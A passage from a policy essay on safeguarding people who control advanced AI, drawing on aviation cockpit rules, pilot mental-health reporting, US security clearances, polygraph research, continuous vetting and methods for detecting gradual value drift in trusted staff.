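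The most common objection was that the rule harms security, because each swap means opening the armoured door, which gives an attacker in the cabin more opportunities. Respondents also mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. A flight attendant can't take over the controls, but on Flight 9525 an attendant wouldn't have needed to. They could have let the captain back in by turning the handle on the inside of the door, if the co-pilot hadn't prevented it.

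EASA relaxed its advice in July 2016, asking each airline to assess the risk and decide for itself. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016), a note for flight operators, called the new guidance "kind of loose". German airlines, including the Lufthansa group, dropped the rule in 2017.

In May 2026 EASA reversed its position again, restoring two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) deals mainly with pilots who become incapacitated, and cites four events involving a pilot alone in the cockpit, the latest a Lufthansa incident in 2024. EASA says experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily, indicates that any new risks from the rule do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

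The new version addresses some of the old objections. The second person's duties include operating the door and raising the alarm. A flight attendant who does the job needs suitable training and more than 12 months' experience with the airline. Airlines should also keep the door open as briefly as possible. The recommendation is still not binding, and an airline can avoid it by showing that other measures are equally safe.

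EASA published no accident or incident rates with its decision, so it's hard to tell how strong the evidence is. Still, ten years of use is a better basis for a decision than a survey of opinions. The agency could have collected data on door openings and attendants' workload from the start, which might have prevented a decade of going back and forth.

### Making disclosure less costly

Since 2021, European Union rules have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to give them access to a peer support program. An assessment at hiring can screen out some unsuitable people, but it could hardly have predicted this co-pilot's illness. He passed a demanding selection process in early 2008 and first became depressed that August.

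Peer support lets a pilot talk confidentially to a trained colleague, who can suggest treatment or help arrange time off. It may reach people who would never approach a manager. But Germanwings pilots already had such a service in 2015 through the Mayday Foundation, set up in 1994. It had about 300 volunteers and helped 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines each year, mostly after stressful incidents. The BEA could not get precise figures on how well peer programs work, partly because the programs are confidential. EASA now counts peer support among the safeguards that "effectively address risk at its source", a stronger claim than the published evidence supports.

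Allowing treated pilots to fly removes one reason to hide an illness. Australia has allowed some pilots to fly on antidepressants since 1987. A study there compared 481 certificate holders who were prescribed the drugs with a matched group who weren't. The antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, compared with 15 and 131 in the other group, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few accidents, the study could have missed a moderate increase in risk, but it doesn't support a blanket ban. The fair comparison is with pilots who hide their depression, who may be more dangerous than either group.

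The United States is still debating reform. In late September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) links the renewed attention to a 2023 case in which prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. The pilot told police he was having a nervous breakdown.

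Ryan (2026) reports in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* that the bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules. The agency would also have to review regularly whether to accept more medicines and treatments, and could receive up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train examiners and reduce its backlog. Shorter waits matter because pilots who report an illness may lose months of work even if the FAA eventually clears them to fly, and none of the provisions Ryan describes would replace their lost pay. The House passed its own version in September 2025, but the Senate amended the bill, so the House must act again before it can become law.

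### Self-reporting by people who control AI

An AI company could require controllers to report illness, addiction or exhaustion that might affect their judgment. Few would comply if reporting ended their career. The French electricity company EDF has a better model. It gives nuclear plant staff who become medically unfit another job at the same salary. EDF's doctors told the BEA they were confident that staff felt free to report sickness, although this was only the doctors' impression.

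An AI company could copy this more easily than an airline, because an engineer who loses access to model weights can still do plenty of useful work, while a grounded pilot can't fly for anyone. The company would have to protect shares and bonuses as well as salary, since they can be worth far more than the salary itself. It should also say in advance who decides when to restore access, on what evidence and how quickly, whereas the co-pilot's waiver specified only that a relapse would invalidate his certificate.

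Doctors and peer supporters would need a written rule for when to break confidentiality. A sensible rule might apply when someone poses a serious and specific danger to others and refuses to step back from sensitive work. Promising total secrecy would repeat the German problem, while reporting every diagnosis would drive people away from treatment. The rule would also have to comply with local medical privacy law.

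Access could also expire by default. EDF disables an employee's electronic entry card when their medical certificate lapses. An AI company could do the same with the credentials that unlock model weights, so that someone who avoided the doctor would lose access. This wouldn't stop a person from lying at the examination.

Even a generous scheme would miss some problems. In the French survey, only about half the pilots said they would report a problem if their careers were safe. Someone with psychosis may not recognise that they are ill, and someone planning harm has no reason to give warning. A chief executive might fear that an admission would frighten investors, even if the board promised to protect their pay. Self-reporting is almost useless against value drift, because a person whose values have slowly changed will probably think the new ones are right.

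## Trust with secrets: what security clearances can and cannot predict

A person who intends to sell secrets will not report the plan to a doctor or a manager, so governments look for warning signs in people's lives. A security clearance is an official decision that someone may have access to secrets. In the United States, that decision depends largely on signs such as debt, foreign ties, dishonesty and addiction. Researchers have studied more than 200 Americans who spied against their country or committed related crimes, and these cases can help test how well those signs work.

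### How officials decide

An applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, with past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records, and interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies add a polygraph test. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

Adjudicators across the executive branch follow Directive 4, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence holds the title of Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover:

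- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct (mainly honesty), criminal conduct and sexual behavior
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. For example, sympathy with a group that uses violence against the government counts against an applicant, but less so if it was brief and came from academic interest.

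The adjudicator weighs all this under what the directive calls the "whole-person concept". The factors include how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether someone could use it to pressure them. As in the nuclear program, the result is an "overall common sense judgment" rather than a score, and any doubt counts against the applicant. An adjudicator can also grant a clearance with a warning. Neither mental health counseling nor a polygraph examiner's reading of the charts can by itself count against anyone.

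Under a 1995 executive order, an applicant who is refused a clearance can usually get written reasons, reply to them, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency still makes the final decision. None of this applies to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, who get access to secrets because of the office they hold.

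The guidelines treat debt and addiction as risks because they create a need for money, and embarrassing secrets because they expose a person to blackmail. Foreign ties may give a person a second loyalty, and someone who lies or breaks the law in private life may also do so when handling secrets. These reasons are plausible, but in 1985 a Pentagon commission complained that the rules "beg for a firmer basis in research". The Defense Department set up a research center the next year, and its staff began collecting public information on every known American spy.

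### What spies had in common

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 cases for the center and found that 80% of the spies had shown at least one behavior or circumstance that the guidelines treat as a concern.

How much this supports the theory depends on how common such problems are among everyone else with a clearance. If a fifth of them had a similar problem, problems would be four times as common among spies. If four-fifths did, an adjudicator would learn nothing from finding one. Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparison group, and they concluded that the warning signs cannot by themselves predict espionage, because so many cleared people have them and so few spy.

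The individual signs are hard to interpret too. Debt appears in 39% of the cases, but the researchers counted only debts that had made the person willing to sell information. An adjudicator looking at an applicant's credit report can't tell which debts will have that effect.

Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, a Defense Security Service analysis of 148 cases, reports that over 42% of the offenders had abused drugs or alcohol. But these offenders were also more likely to be caught before they had passed anything on. Substance abuse may therefore make spies easier to catch, whether or not it makes people more likely to spy, and sober spies may be missing from the data.

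The evidence on foreign ties is somewhat better. Fischer found that 39% of the spies had foreign relatives, substantially more than among cleared staff in general. The share was 70% among those a foreign intelligence service had recruited. Yet in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives came from friendly countries. Rejecting everyone with known foreign relatives would have excluded a great many loyal people and missed most of the spies.

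Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) later tested the guidelines more directly in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*. They broke the guidelines into 75 specific warning signs and looked for each in 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material. The most common signs involved foreign ties, personal conduct and mishandling secrets. Signs involving money, alcohol, drugs and sex were among the least common. Money was still the most frequent motive, but people can want money without being in debt. The researchers also counted all behavior before arrest, including behavior during the period of the crime. Mishandling secrets therefore nearly describes the offense itself, and it would have been of little use to whoever granted the clearance.

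Motives have also changed. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, identified the only or main motive of 209 offenders, grouped by when they began:

| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Pleasing someone else | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
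| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Blackmail and threats, the reason for much of the investigation into private lives, account for only five cases, none of which began after 1979. Either vetting has kept out people who could be blackmailed, or foreign services rarely need to coerce anyone because most spies volunteer. Divided loyalty has become almost as common a main motive as money, and it is much harder to detect from a credit report. The directive acknowledges that "there is no positive test for allegiance".

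Of the 67 people in the latest group, 29 held no clearance when they began. Part of the increase comes from prosecutors treating more offenses, such as illegal exports, as espionage. But across the whole period, a third of the offenders without clearances had an accomplice with access to secrets, and others sold what they remembered from an old job.

### When people decide to spy

Very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. The most direct evidence comes from Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed convicted spies in prison. *Espionage*, an earlier article by Fischer for the Defense Department's security institute, reports that none of the 30 people studied had taken a position of trust in order to betray it.

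That is a small sample of people who were caught and agreed to talk. If one spy in twenty had planned to spy from the start, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about a fifth of the time. There are also known exceptions. Larry Wu-tai Chin seems to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as a student, before he joined the CIA in 1952, and spied until his arrest in 1985. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and told him to find a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst, and he and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for 30 years. Only a fifth of the spies in the 2002 study spied for at least five years. People who join in order to spy may be rare but do more than their share of the damage.

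Everyone else decides to spy after being vetted. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 27% of spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began spying, but acknowledge that many people have such trouble in any eight months. *Psychology of Espionage*, a CIA article, treats crisis as one of three conditions for spying, along with a troubled personality and an easy opportunity. A background check can reveal something about personality, but it is unlikely to predict a crisis such as a divorce.

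The clearance system can even add to a personal crisis. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on stealth aircraft, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. He feared he would lose his clearance and his job after an upcoming routine reinvestigation. He tried to sell documents to the Soviets to pay off the debts before anyone found them, and the FBI caught him.

In 1983, Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, was distressed and isolated as a gay man in the military. He told his supervisors that he didn't want the job anymore and that they needed to take his clearance, which is what a security officer would want him to do. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counseling and kept him in the job. He went to the East Germans, who were careful to be kind to him, and gave them secrets for years.

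### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, fitted the theory well. He was drinking heavily and short of money after a divorce when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying, and colleagues accepted his story that the money came from his wife's family. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

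The guidelines covered the right concerns in his case, but the CIA didn't check his answers well enough. Better financial checks might catch others like him. About half of the 84 spies in the 2002 study who acted mainly for money made purchases that seemed beyond their means, though by then they had already sold something.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, led a strait-laced private life that gave investigators less to notice. He spied for Moscow on and off for about 20 years until his arrest in 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph test. In the late 1980s it assigned him to study possible Soviet sources inside the FBI, which in effect meant looking for himself. His job also let him check whether anyone suspected him.

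Earl Pitts, another FBI counterintelligence agent, also sold information to the KGB, from 1987 to 1992, and then moved into personnel security and security education. His former Soviet handler eventually exposed him. Different questions on the clearance form would not have helped much with either man. The FBI needed people outside the counterintelligence office to check the agents who worked there, using records those agents could not read.

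Ana Montes agreed to spy for Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student, recruited her, and in March 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba on false passports. According to Herbig, Cuban officers trained them in coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraphs. Montes joined the agency later that year and became its leading specialist on Cuba. She passed a polygraph test in 1994 and kept spying until her arrest in September 2001.

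Montes acted out of opposition to US policy in Latin America. She had no suspicious wealth, and monitoring her for a change of values would have helped little because they hadn't changed. Only evidence from before the agency hired her could have exposed her at the start, such as the trip to Cuba or a candid account from a fellow student. Questioning every applicant about their politics would be a poor remedy, since many loyal people disagree with their government, and governments have often used such questions against the innocent.

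Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who obtained or kept a clearance while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The best-known assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a scientific committee wrote to advise the US government. It imagines an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiner has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, and the committee worked out the results for a lenient and a strict choice:

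| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mild reaction counts as failing | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Only a strong reaction counts as failing | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the second, the figure is about 1 in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs.

These figures are based on a test that would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time, which the committee thought was better than real screening could achieve. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most of them mock crimes. Screening questions are often vaguer than a question about an incident, such as "Did you take the file yesterday?", which has a clear answer. An honest employee who once said too much at dinner may worry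 when asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" People can also learn to control their reactions, and a foreign intelligence service has a strong reason to teach them.

Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually give patients who screen positive a more accurate test. No such test exists for people who fail a polygraph, so the committee advised agencies to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate. The current ban on penalizing people for polygraph chart readings alone is consistent with that advice.

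Later research has not strengthened the case for polygraph screening. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, both longtime critics of the technique, reviewed the work published since the report and concluded that the report's main findings still stood.

Polygraphs do seem to get people to confess, and the committee accepted that they probably discourage some violations. Both effects depend on employees believing that the machine works. If security officials believe it too, they may relax their other precautions.

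### What the count of spies leaves out

Defenders of clearances can fairly object that a list of known spies is a poor measure of the benefits of vetting. It omits the applicants adjudicators rejected, some of whom might have spied, and people who never applied because they had something to hide.

If adjudicators reject most applicants with severe debts, few cleared spies will have severe debts, and debt will look less dangerous in studies of spies than it is. Jaros and colleagues may have found few financial warning signs partly because vetting worked. But vetting has not always kept out even the obvious risks. The Navy gave John Walker access to its codes despite his convictions for burglary.

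The evidence for deterrence is indirect. Many of the spies in Project Slammer said they had seen almost no chance that co-workers would notice and report them, and people who expect to be caught presumably spy less often. But these accounts concern detection by colleagues rather than by background checks, and in Cavanagh's case fear of the check made matters worse.

Clearances also give an employer leverage. Cleared staff must answer questions truthfully and report foreign contacts, so an agency can act on a lie or an omission without proving espionage. The best example is probably David Boone, an Army codebreaker who volunteered to spy for the Soviets in 1988. Investigators noticed his debts during a reinvestigation in 1990 and revoked his access, and he left the Army the next year. Nobody suspected him of spying until much later, and the FBI caught him in a sting in 1998. Vetting had cut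 off an active spy's access without identifying him as a spy, so a count of spies exposed by vetting would not include him.

Researchers know of 35 Americans who were spying or trying to in 1985, the worst year on record, when about 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. That is very few, but nobody knows how many there would have been without vetting. Governments could learn more by following rejected applicants into other jobs to see whether they commit more fraud or theft than similar people who were accepted. They could also vary the timing of reinvestigations at random and compare what people admit. Until someone does this, the case for clearances rests on plausible reasoning and a few good examples.

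Herbig and Wiskoff thought the government spent too much on checking applicants and too little on people who had held positions of trust for years. They favored ongoing checks, many of which are now automated. They wanted agencies to assess jobs as well as people, because some jobs offer far more opportunity for espionage than others.

### Clearances for people who control AI

An AI company could use much of this system, though it would have less access to police and intelligence records than a government. The case is strongest for verifying what applicants say about their past and requiring staff with access to model weights to report foreign approaches and unexplained income. Both give the company information it can act on without having to predict who will betray it.

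Many AI researchers were born abroad, so a company that treated family overseas as disqualifying would lose a large part of its staff. It would be better to ask whether a foreign government could threaten or reward a particular person, and to offer that person help if it tries.

Staff who ask to give up their access, as Carney did, should get the same pay protection as those who report an illness. Reinvestigations at unpredictable times would give someone like Cavanagh less of a deadline to panic about, and a standing offer of help with debts would give him another way to deal with them. An appeal panel with members from outside the security team would protect staff from a suspicious manager.

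Former employees are harder to deal with because revoking their passwords doesn't erase what they remember. Of the 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their own memory of secrets. Nobody can memorize a model's weights, but a researcher can remember how the company trained it.

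## Gradual change: can anyone tell when a trusted person's values shift?

Most known American spies decided to spy only after the government had cleared them. Some had a crisis first, such as a divorce, that an alert manager could have noticed. Value drift, the gradual change in what a person cares about or will do, involves no such event.

### What counts as value drift

A trusted employee who does something shocking after ten years in the job may have undergone value drift. They may also have planned it from the start, been under severe pressure, or changed their mind for good reasons. The explanation matters because better screening at entry might catch someone who planned it, and financial or medical help might relieve the pressure, but neither would do much about drift.

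Ana Montes belongs with the planners, since she had agreed to spy for Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her.

Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, seems to have been under pressure. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), quote an interview in which he described his mother's sudden death and then his wife's cancer, which killed her about three years later. He did most of his spying in those three years. Grief may have changed what he was willing to do without changing what he cared about. To tell, one would have to know whether he stopped once the pressure lifted, and a convicted spy's own account can't settle that.

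An engineer might join an AI company believing that it should publish its model weights, then change their mind when tests show that the newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a big change, but the engineer can say what caused it and when, and their earlier self would probably have agreed after seeing the same tests. Someone whose values have drifted will usually have reasons too, but their earlier self would have rejected those reasons.

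Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, comes closest to value drift. Shaw and Sellers list the warnings: insubordination, a letter to Congress complaining of his treatment, a reprimand from George Washington, and his refusal of a command Washington offered him. Washington apparently didn't realise how disaffected Arnold had become. Arnold is an imperfect example because he also had money troubles and war injuries, and because people did notice his outbursts, though nobody connected them. A purer case of value drift would leave fewer traces, which is probably why good historical examples are hard to find.

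### What continuous evaluation detects

The US government used to re-examine people with clearances every five to ten years. Continuous evaluation, which the government now calls continuous vetting, replaces these reviews with ongoing automated searches of records. It is a central part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the main continuous vetting service. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and of public records. A privacy notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also lists credit, foreign travel and commercial databases. When a search produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating. They may then help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. Federal News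 Network reports that the automated checks do not cover social media.

DCSA's director told reporters that the agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders by December 2024 (Defense One, 2025). Enrollment has been slower for staff in "public trust" jobs that do not involve national security. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that 54% of these staff are enrolled, compared with 78% of everyone the government vets. DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

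Alerts can arrive years sooner than a scheduled review. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes one that officials received and confirmed eight years before the person's next reinvestigation. But staff still have to read the alerts. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department rated 92% of them low-risk and 2% high-risk, which would be about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months.

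Auditors have found out more about how the government runs the system than about whether it catches dangerous people. In a review that used enrollment figures from March 2021, GAO found that the intelligence director's office had set rules for enrolling people but had not assessed how well the program performed. Agencies later told GAO that the reform's main benefit was up-to-date information about their staff, and that most of their difficulties involved technology and resources. In 2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delayed improvements were limiting the effectiveness of continuous vetting.

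The number of alerts shows little about how useful they are. It would be better to know how many gave the agency information that neither the employee nor anyone else had already reported, a measure listed in the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026). Even a high share would only show that the system finds unreported events.

All of these databases record events. One of them, Rap Back, is an FBI service that notifies an agency when something new appears on an employee's criminal record. It produced 2,232 alerts in part of 2024, 1,258 of them for arrests, according to ClearanceJobs (2024). A foreclosure or a suspicious payment can also trigger an alert. None of the databases detects changes in belief, so an employee who gradually comes to think that the rules don't apply to them will have a clean record until they break a law or miss a payment.

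Continuous vetting produces no alerts worth acting on for most people. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job board's guide to the reform, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. The other 99 or so might be loyal or might be changing in ways that no database records. The old reinvestigations could include interviews with people who knew the employee and might have mentioned a change. Continuous vetting is clearly better at finding arrests and debts, but it may be slightly worse at detecting value drift.

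### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers offer a fuller account of how an employee becomes dangerous, which they call the "critical path". It has four elements, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

- Predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a hostile group.
- Stress, which can be personal, professional or financial.
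- Concerning behavior that managers or colleagues can see, such as security violations or fights with co-workers.
- A poor response from the organization, which may ignore the behavior or react so harshly that it makes things worse.

Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave a huge collection of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, is one example. Manning had longstanding psychological problems and connections to hackers. Bullying, family trouble and difficulties in the military added stress. Warning signs followed, including a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility and a violent reaction to a counseling session about her work. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified information.

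The last element may be the most useful, because it is the only one an employer fully controls. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure computer systems. They also describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's network several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. An employer that finds a worrying change in someone needs a response between doing nothing and dismissing them abruptly.

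The evidence for the path is fairly weak. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 analysis in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government, but, like the studies of spies' debts, they offer no comparison group. They also say that the science of determining security risks is still in its infancy and that its ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established".

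The path also fits some kinds of insider better than others. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", and nearly all the insiders in their examples are visibly troubled. But an executive at an AI company could be healthy, popular and successful, and over several years get used to making decisions that the board once made. A promotion might count as a stressor, because Shaw and Sellers include positive events that bring new responsibilities. Even so, the executive would have no grievance or record of misconduct, and colleagues would probably see a confident leader.

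### What Teixeira's colleagues saw

Even when colleagues notice something, they may not report it. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in a Massachusetts Air National Guard intelligence unit, maintained top-secret systems and could read what was on them. According to the FBI, he began posting secrets to an online chat group as early as February 2022, first as rewritten text and then, from about January 2023, as photographs of documents. Agents arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty in 2024.

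The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which people in the unit noticed that he was seeking out intelligence he didn't need:

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor but wrote nothing down |
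| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing it again and making notes | Told him to shred the note, without checking that he did, and wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he seemed to know secrets he had no need to know | Ordered him to stop and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and gave security officials a heavily toned-down account |

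Security officials never saw the memos. The inspector general concluded that three people knew they had a duty to report and intentionally did not. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Full reports would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people (WBUR, 2023), though investigators found no evidence that the leaker's supervisors knew about the leaks (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

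Other people each had some of the information. The background investigation had found some negative information about Teixeira. It wasn't enough to deny him a clearance, and nobody passed it on to his unit. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known. Continuous vetting didn't help either. Federal Times reported that the Defense Department had announced in 2021 that all its clearance holders were in the program. But the program checks for records such as arrests and debts, and reading files at work doesn't create those.

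In this case, a junior employee repeatedly committed misconduct in plain view, despite direct orders to stop. Colleagues who won't report that are unlikely to report that a senior person's opinions have been changing. An AI company could make reporting easier by letting staff go straight to a security officer outside their team, and by promising that the first step would be mild, so that they had less reason to fear an overreaction.

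### Adding up small changes

Teixeira's unit dealt with each incident largely in isolation from the others. Regular reviewers can make the same mistake if they compare a person only with the previous review. Suppose an agency could score how far an employee's values had moved in a dangerous direction, and investigated anyone whose score had risen by more than 5 points since the last review. An employee whose score rose 2 points before each of ten reviews would never be investigated, despite a total rise of 20 points.

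Factories have a similar problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and one solution is a cumulative-sum chart. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero and changes at each review:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the change since the last review, and k is an allowance for ordinary change. The total grows when someone moves by more than the allowance and shrinks when they move by less, but it can't fall below zero. With k set at 1 and an alarm when S exceeds 5, the chart for this employee would look like this:

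| Review | Change since last review | Total change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 (alarm) |

Comparing the employee with how they were on their first day would be simpler and would raise the alarm at the third review. But most people change a fair amount over a long career, so that method would eventually flag nearly everyone. The allowance prevents this, but it also misses any drift slower than k. An employee who moved 0.9 points between each review and the next would have moved 90 points after a hundred reviews, and S would still be zero. A smaller allowance would catch slower drift but flag more harmless people.

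The chart also needs fairly accurate scores. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so about 12% of people who hadn't changed would seem to have risen by more than 5 points since their last review. Real questionnaires have errors too. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) reports results from people who took two short personality tests twice, two weeks apart. Their two sets of answers correlated at about 0.80 on one test and 0.92 on the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hardly anyone's personality changes in two weeks, so most of the difference was presumably error.

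### Why values are hard to score

A more basic problem is that nobody has agreed what to score. Psychologists have questionnaires that ask how important people find values like security, achievement and power, but a higher rating for power might reflect either a dangerous change in an engineer or just a promotion to manager. A baseline taken on the first day would also be unreliable for someone hired at 22, because people tend to change more when they are young. And employees who know that their access depends on their answers have a reason to give the ones their employer wants.

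Reviewers can drift too. If an employee and a reviewer both move 2 points a year in the same direction, the reviewer will see no change. This seems most likely when they work in the same place and get used to the same things. In Teixeira's unit, members described trusting co-workers without checking what those co-workers were entitled to see, and the inspector general found a permissive culture. A reviewer from that culture might well have given him a normal score.

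Employees could be asked to judge how much their own values have drifted, but people may not be good at this. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, of whom 2,717 rated the importance of ten basic values. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds expected less change by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered since 30. The gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear.

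To check whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, the researchers used a separate study that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely people's two sets of answers agreed, with a lower number meaning more change. The figure was 0.52 for real change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, this check covered personality rather than values, and the two studies used different questionnaires.

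The psychologist and writer Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticised the researchers for not following the same people over time. He also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If they think they are as likely to become more outgoing as less, their best guess for that trait is no change. The researchers had partly dealt with this by asking another group only how much they would change as people, and had found the same gap. They did not repeat that check for values.

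Molouki and colleagues measured the personality and values of 155 students twice, a year apart, and of 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. They were especially poor at predicting change for the worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by about 12.

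These results probably overstate the problem. Random errors in two questionnaires look like real change, and grouping people by whether their scores fell picks out those whose scores fell partly by chance. The results for other traits are also mixed. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion' (2020)* defends an earlier finding that most American adults predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. But life satisfaction isn't a value, and there is still reasonably good evidence that people underestimate changes in their values. An engineer who sincerely promises never to help a chief executive get around the board may be too confident about what they will think in ten years.

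### Commitments made in advance

A company could avoid some of these problems by asking controllers to write down, before they get access, what they will refuse to do. Outsiders would keep the document and later compare it with the controller's conduct. A new chief executive might write, "I will not use an unreleased model in a dispute with the board." Reviewers would then have a fixed baseline, and they could check what the chief executive had done with the model instead of scoring anyone's values.

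Written commitments could also help the outsiders tell drift from a change of mind. A controller who wants to abandon a commitment would have to tell them beforehand and give reasons. The engineer who turned against publishing weights, for example, could point to the new tests. The outsiders should be more suspicious if a controller breaks a commitment first and explains it afterwards. They should also make honest changes fairly easy, or controllers will write commitments too vague to break. The company could reduce the temptation to be vague by supplying the main questions.

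But a document can drift just as a person can. In the second year, the chief executive might ask for permission to use the unreleased model to draft routine board papers, then to predict directors' objections, and later to work out how to replace the directors who object. Each request goes only a little further than the last, so the outsiders should compare every new version of the document with the original.

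The outsiders' own standards may change as well. One remedy is to have each controller answer the same hypothetical cases when they start and every few years afterwards. The outsiders would read the old and new answers together, with the dates removed, and say which set they would rather see from someone in the job. Because they read both sets at once, they would judge them by the same standard. If the outsiders had drifted in the same direction as the controller, they could still see that the answers were different, but they might prefer the new ones.

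None of this would catch a controller who remembers the right answers and repeats them. It also wouldn't cover situations that nobody foresaw, which may matter most with a new technology. The outsiders would need logs of how the controller had used the models and an income that didn't depend on the controller's approval.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether such commitments work for people in positions of trust. A company could find out fairly quickly how often its staff broke their commitments or asked to weaken them. It would take much longer to learn whether the people who did so were more dangerous, because serious betrayals are rare.

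## Monitoring trusted staff with AI, and what it costs

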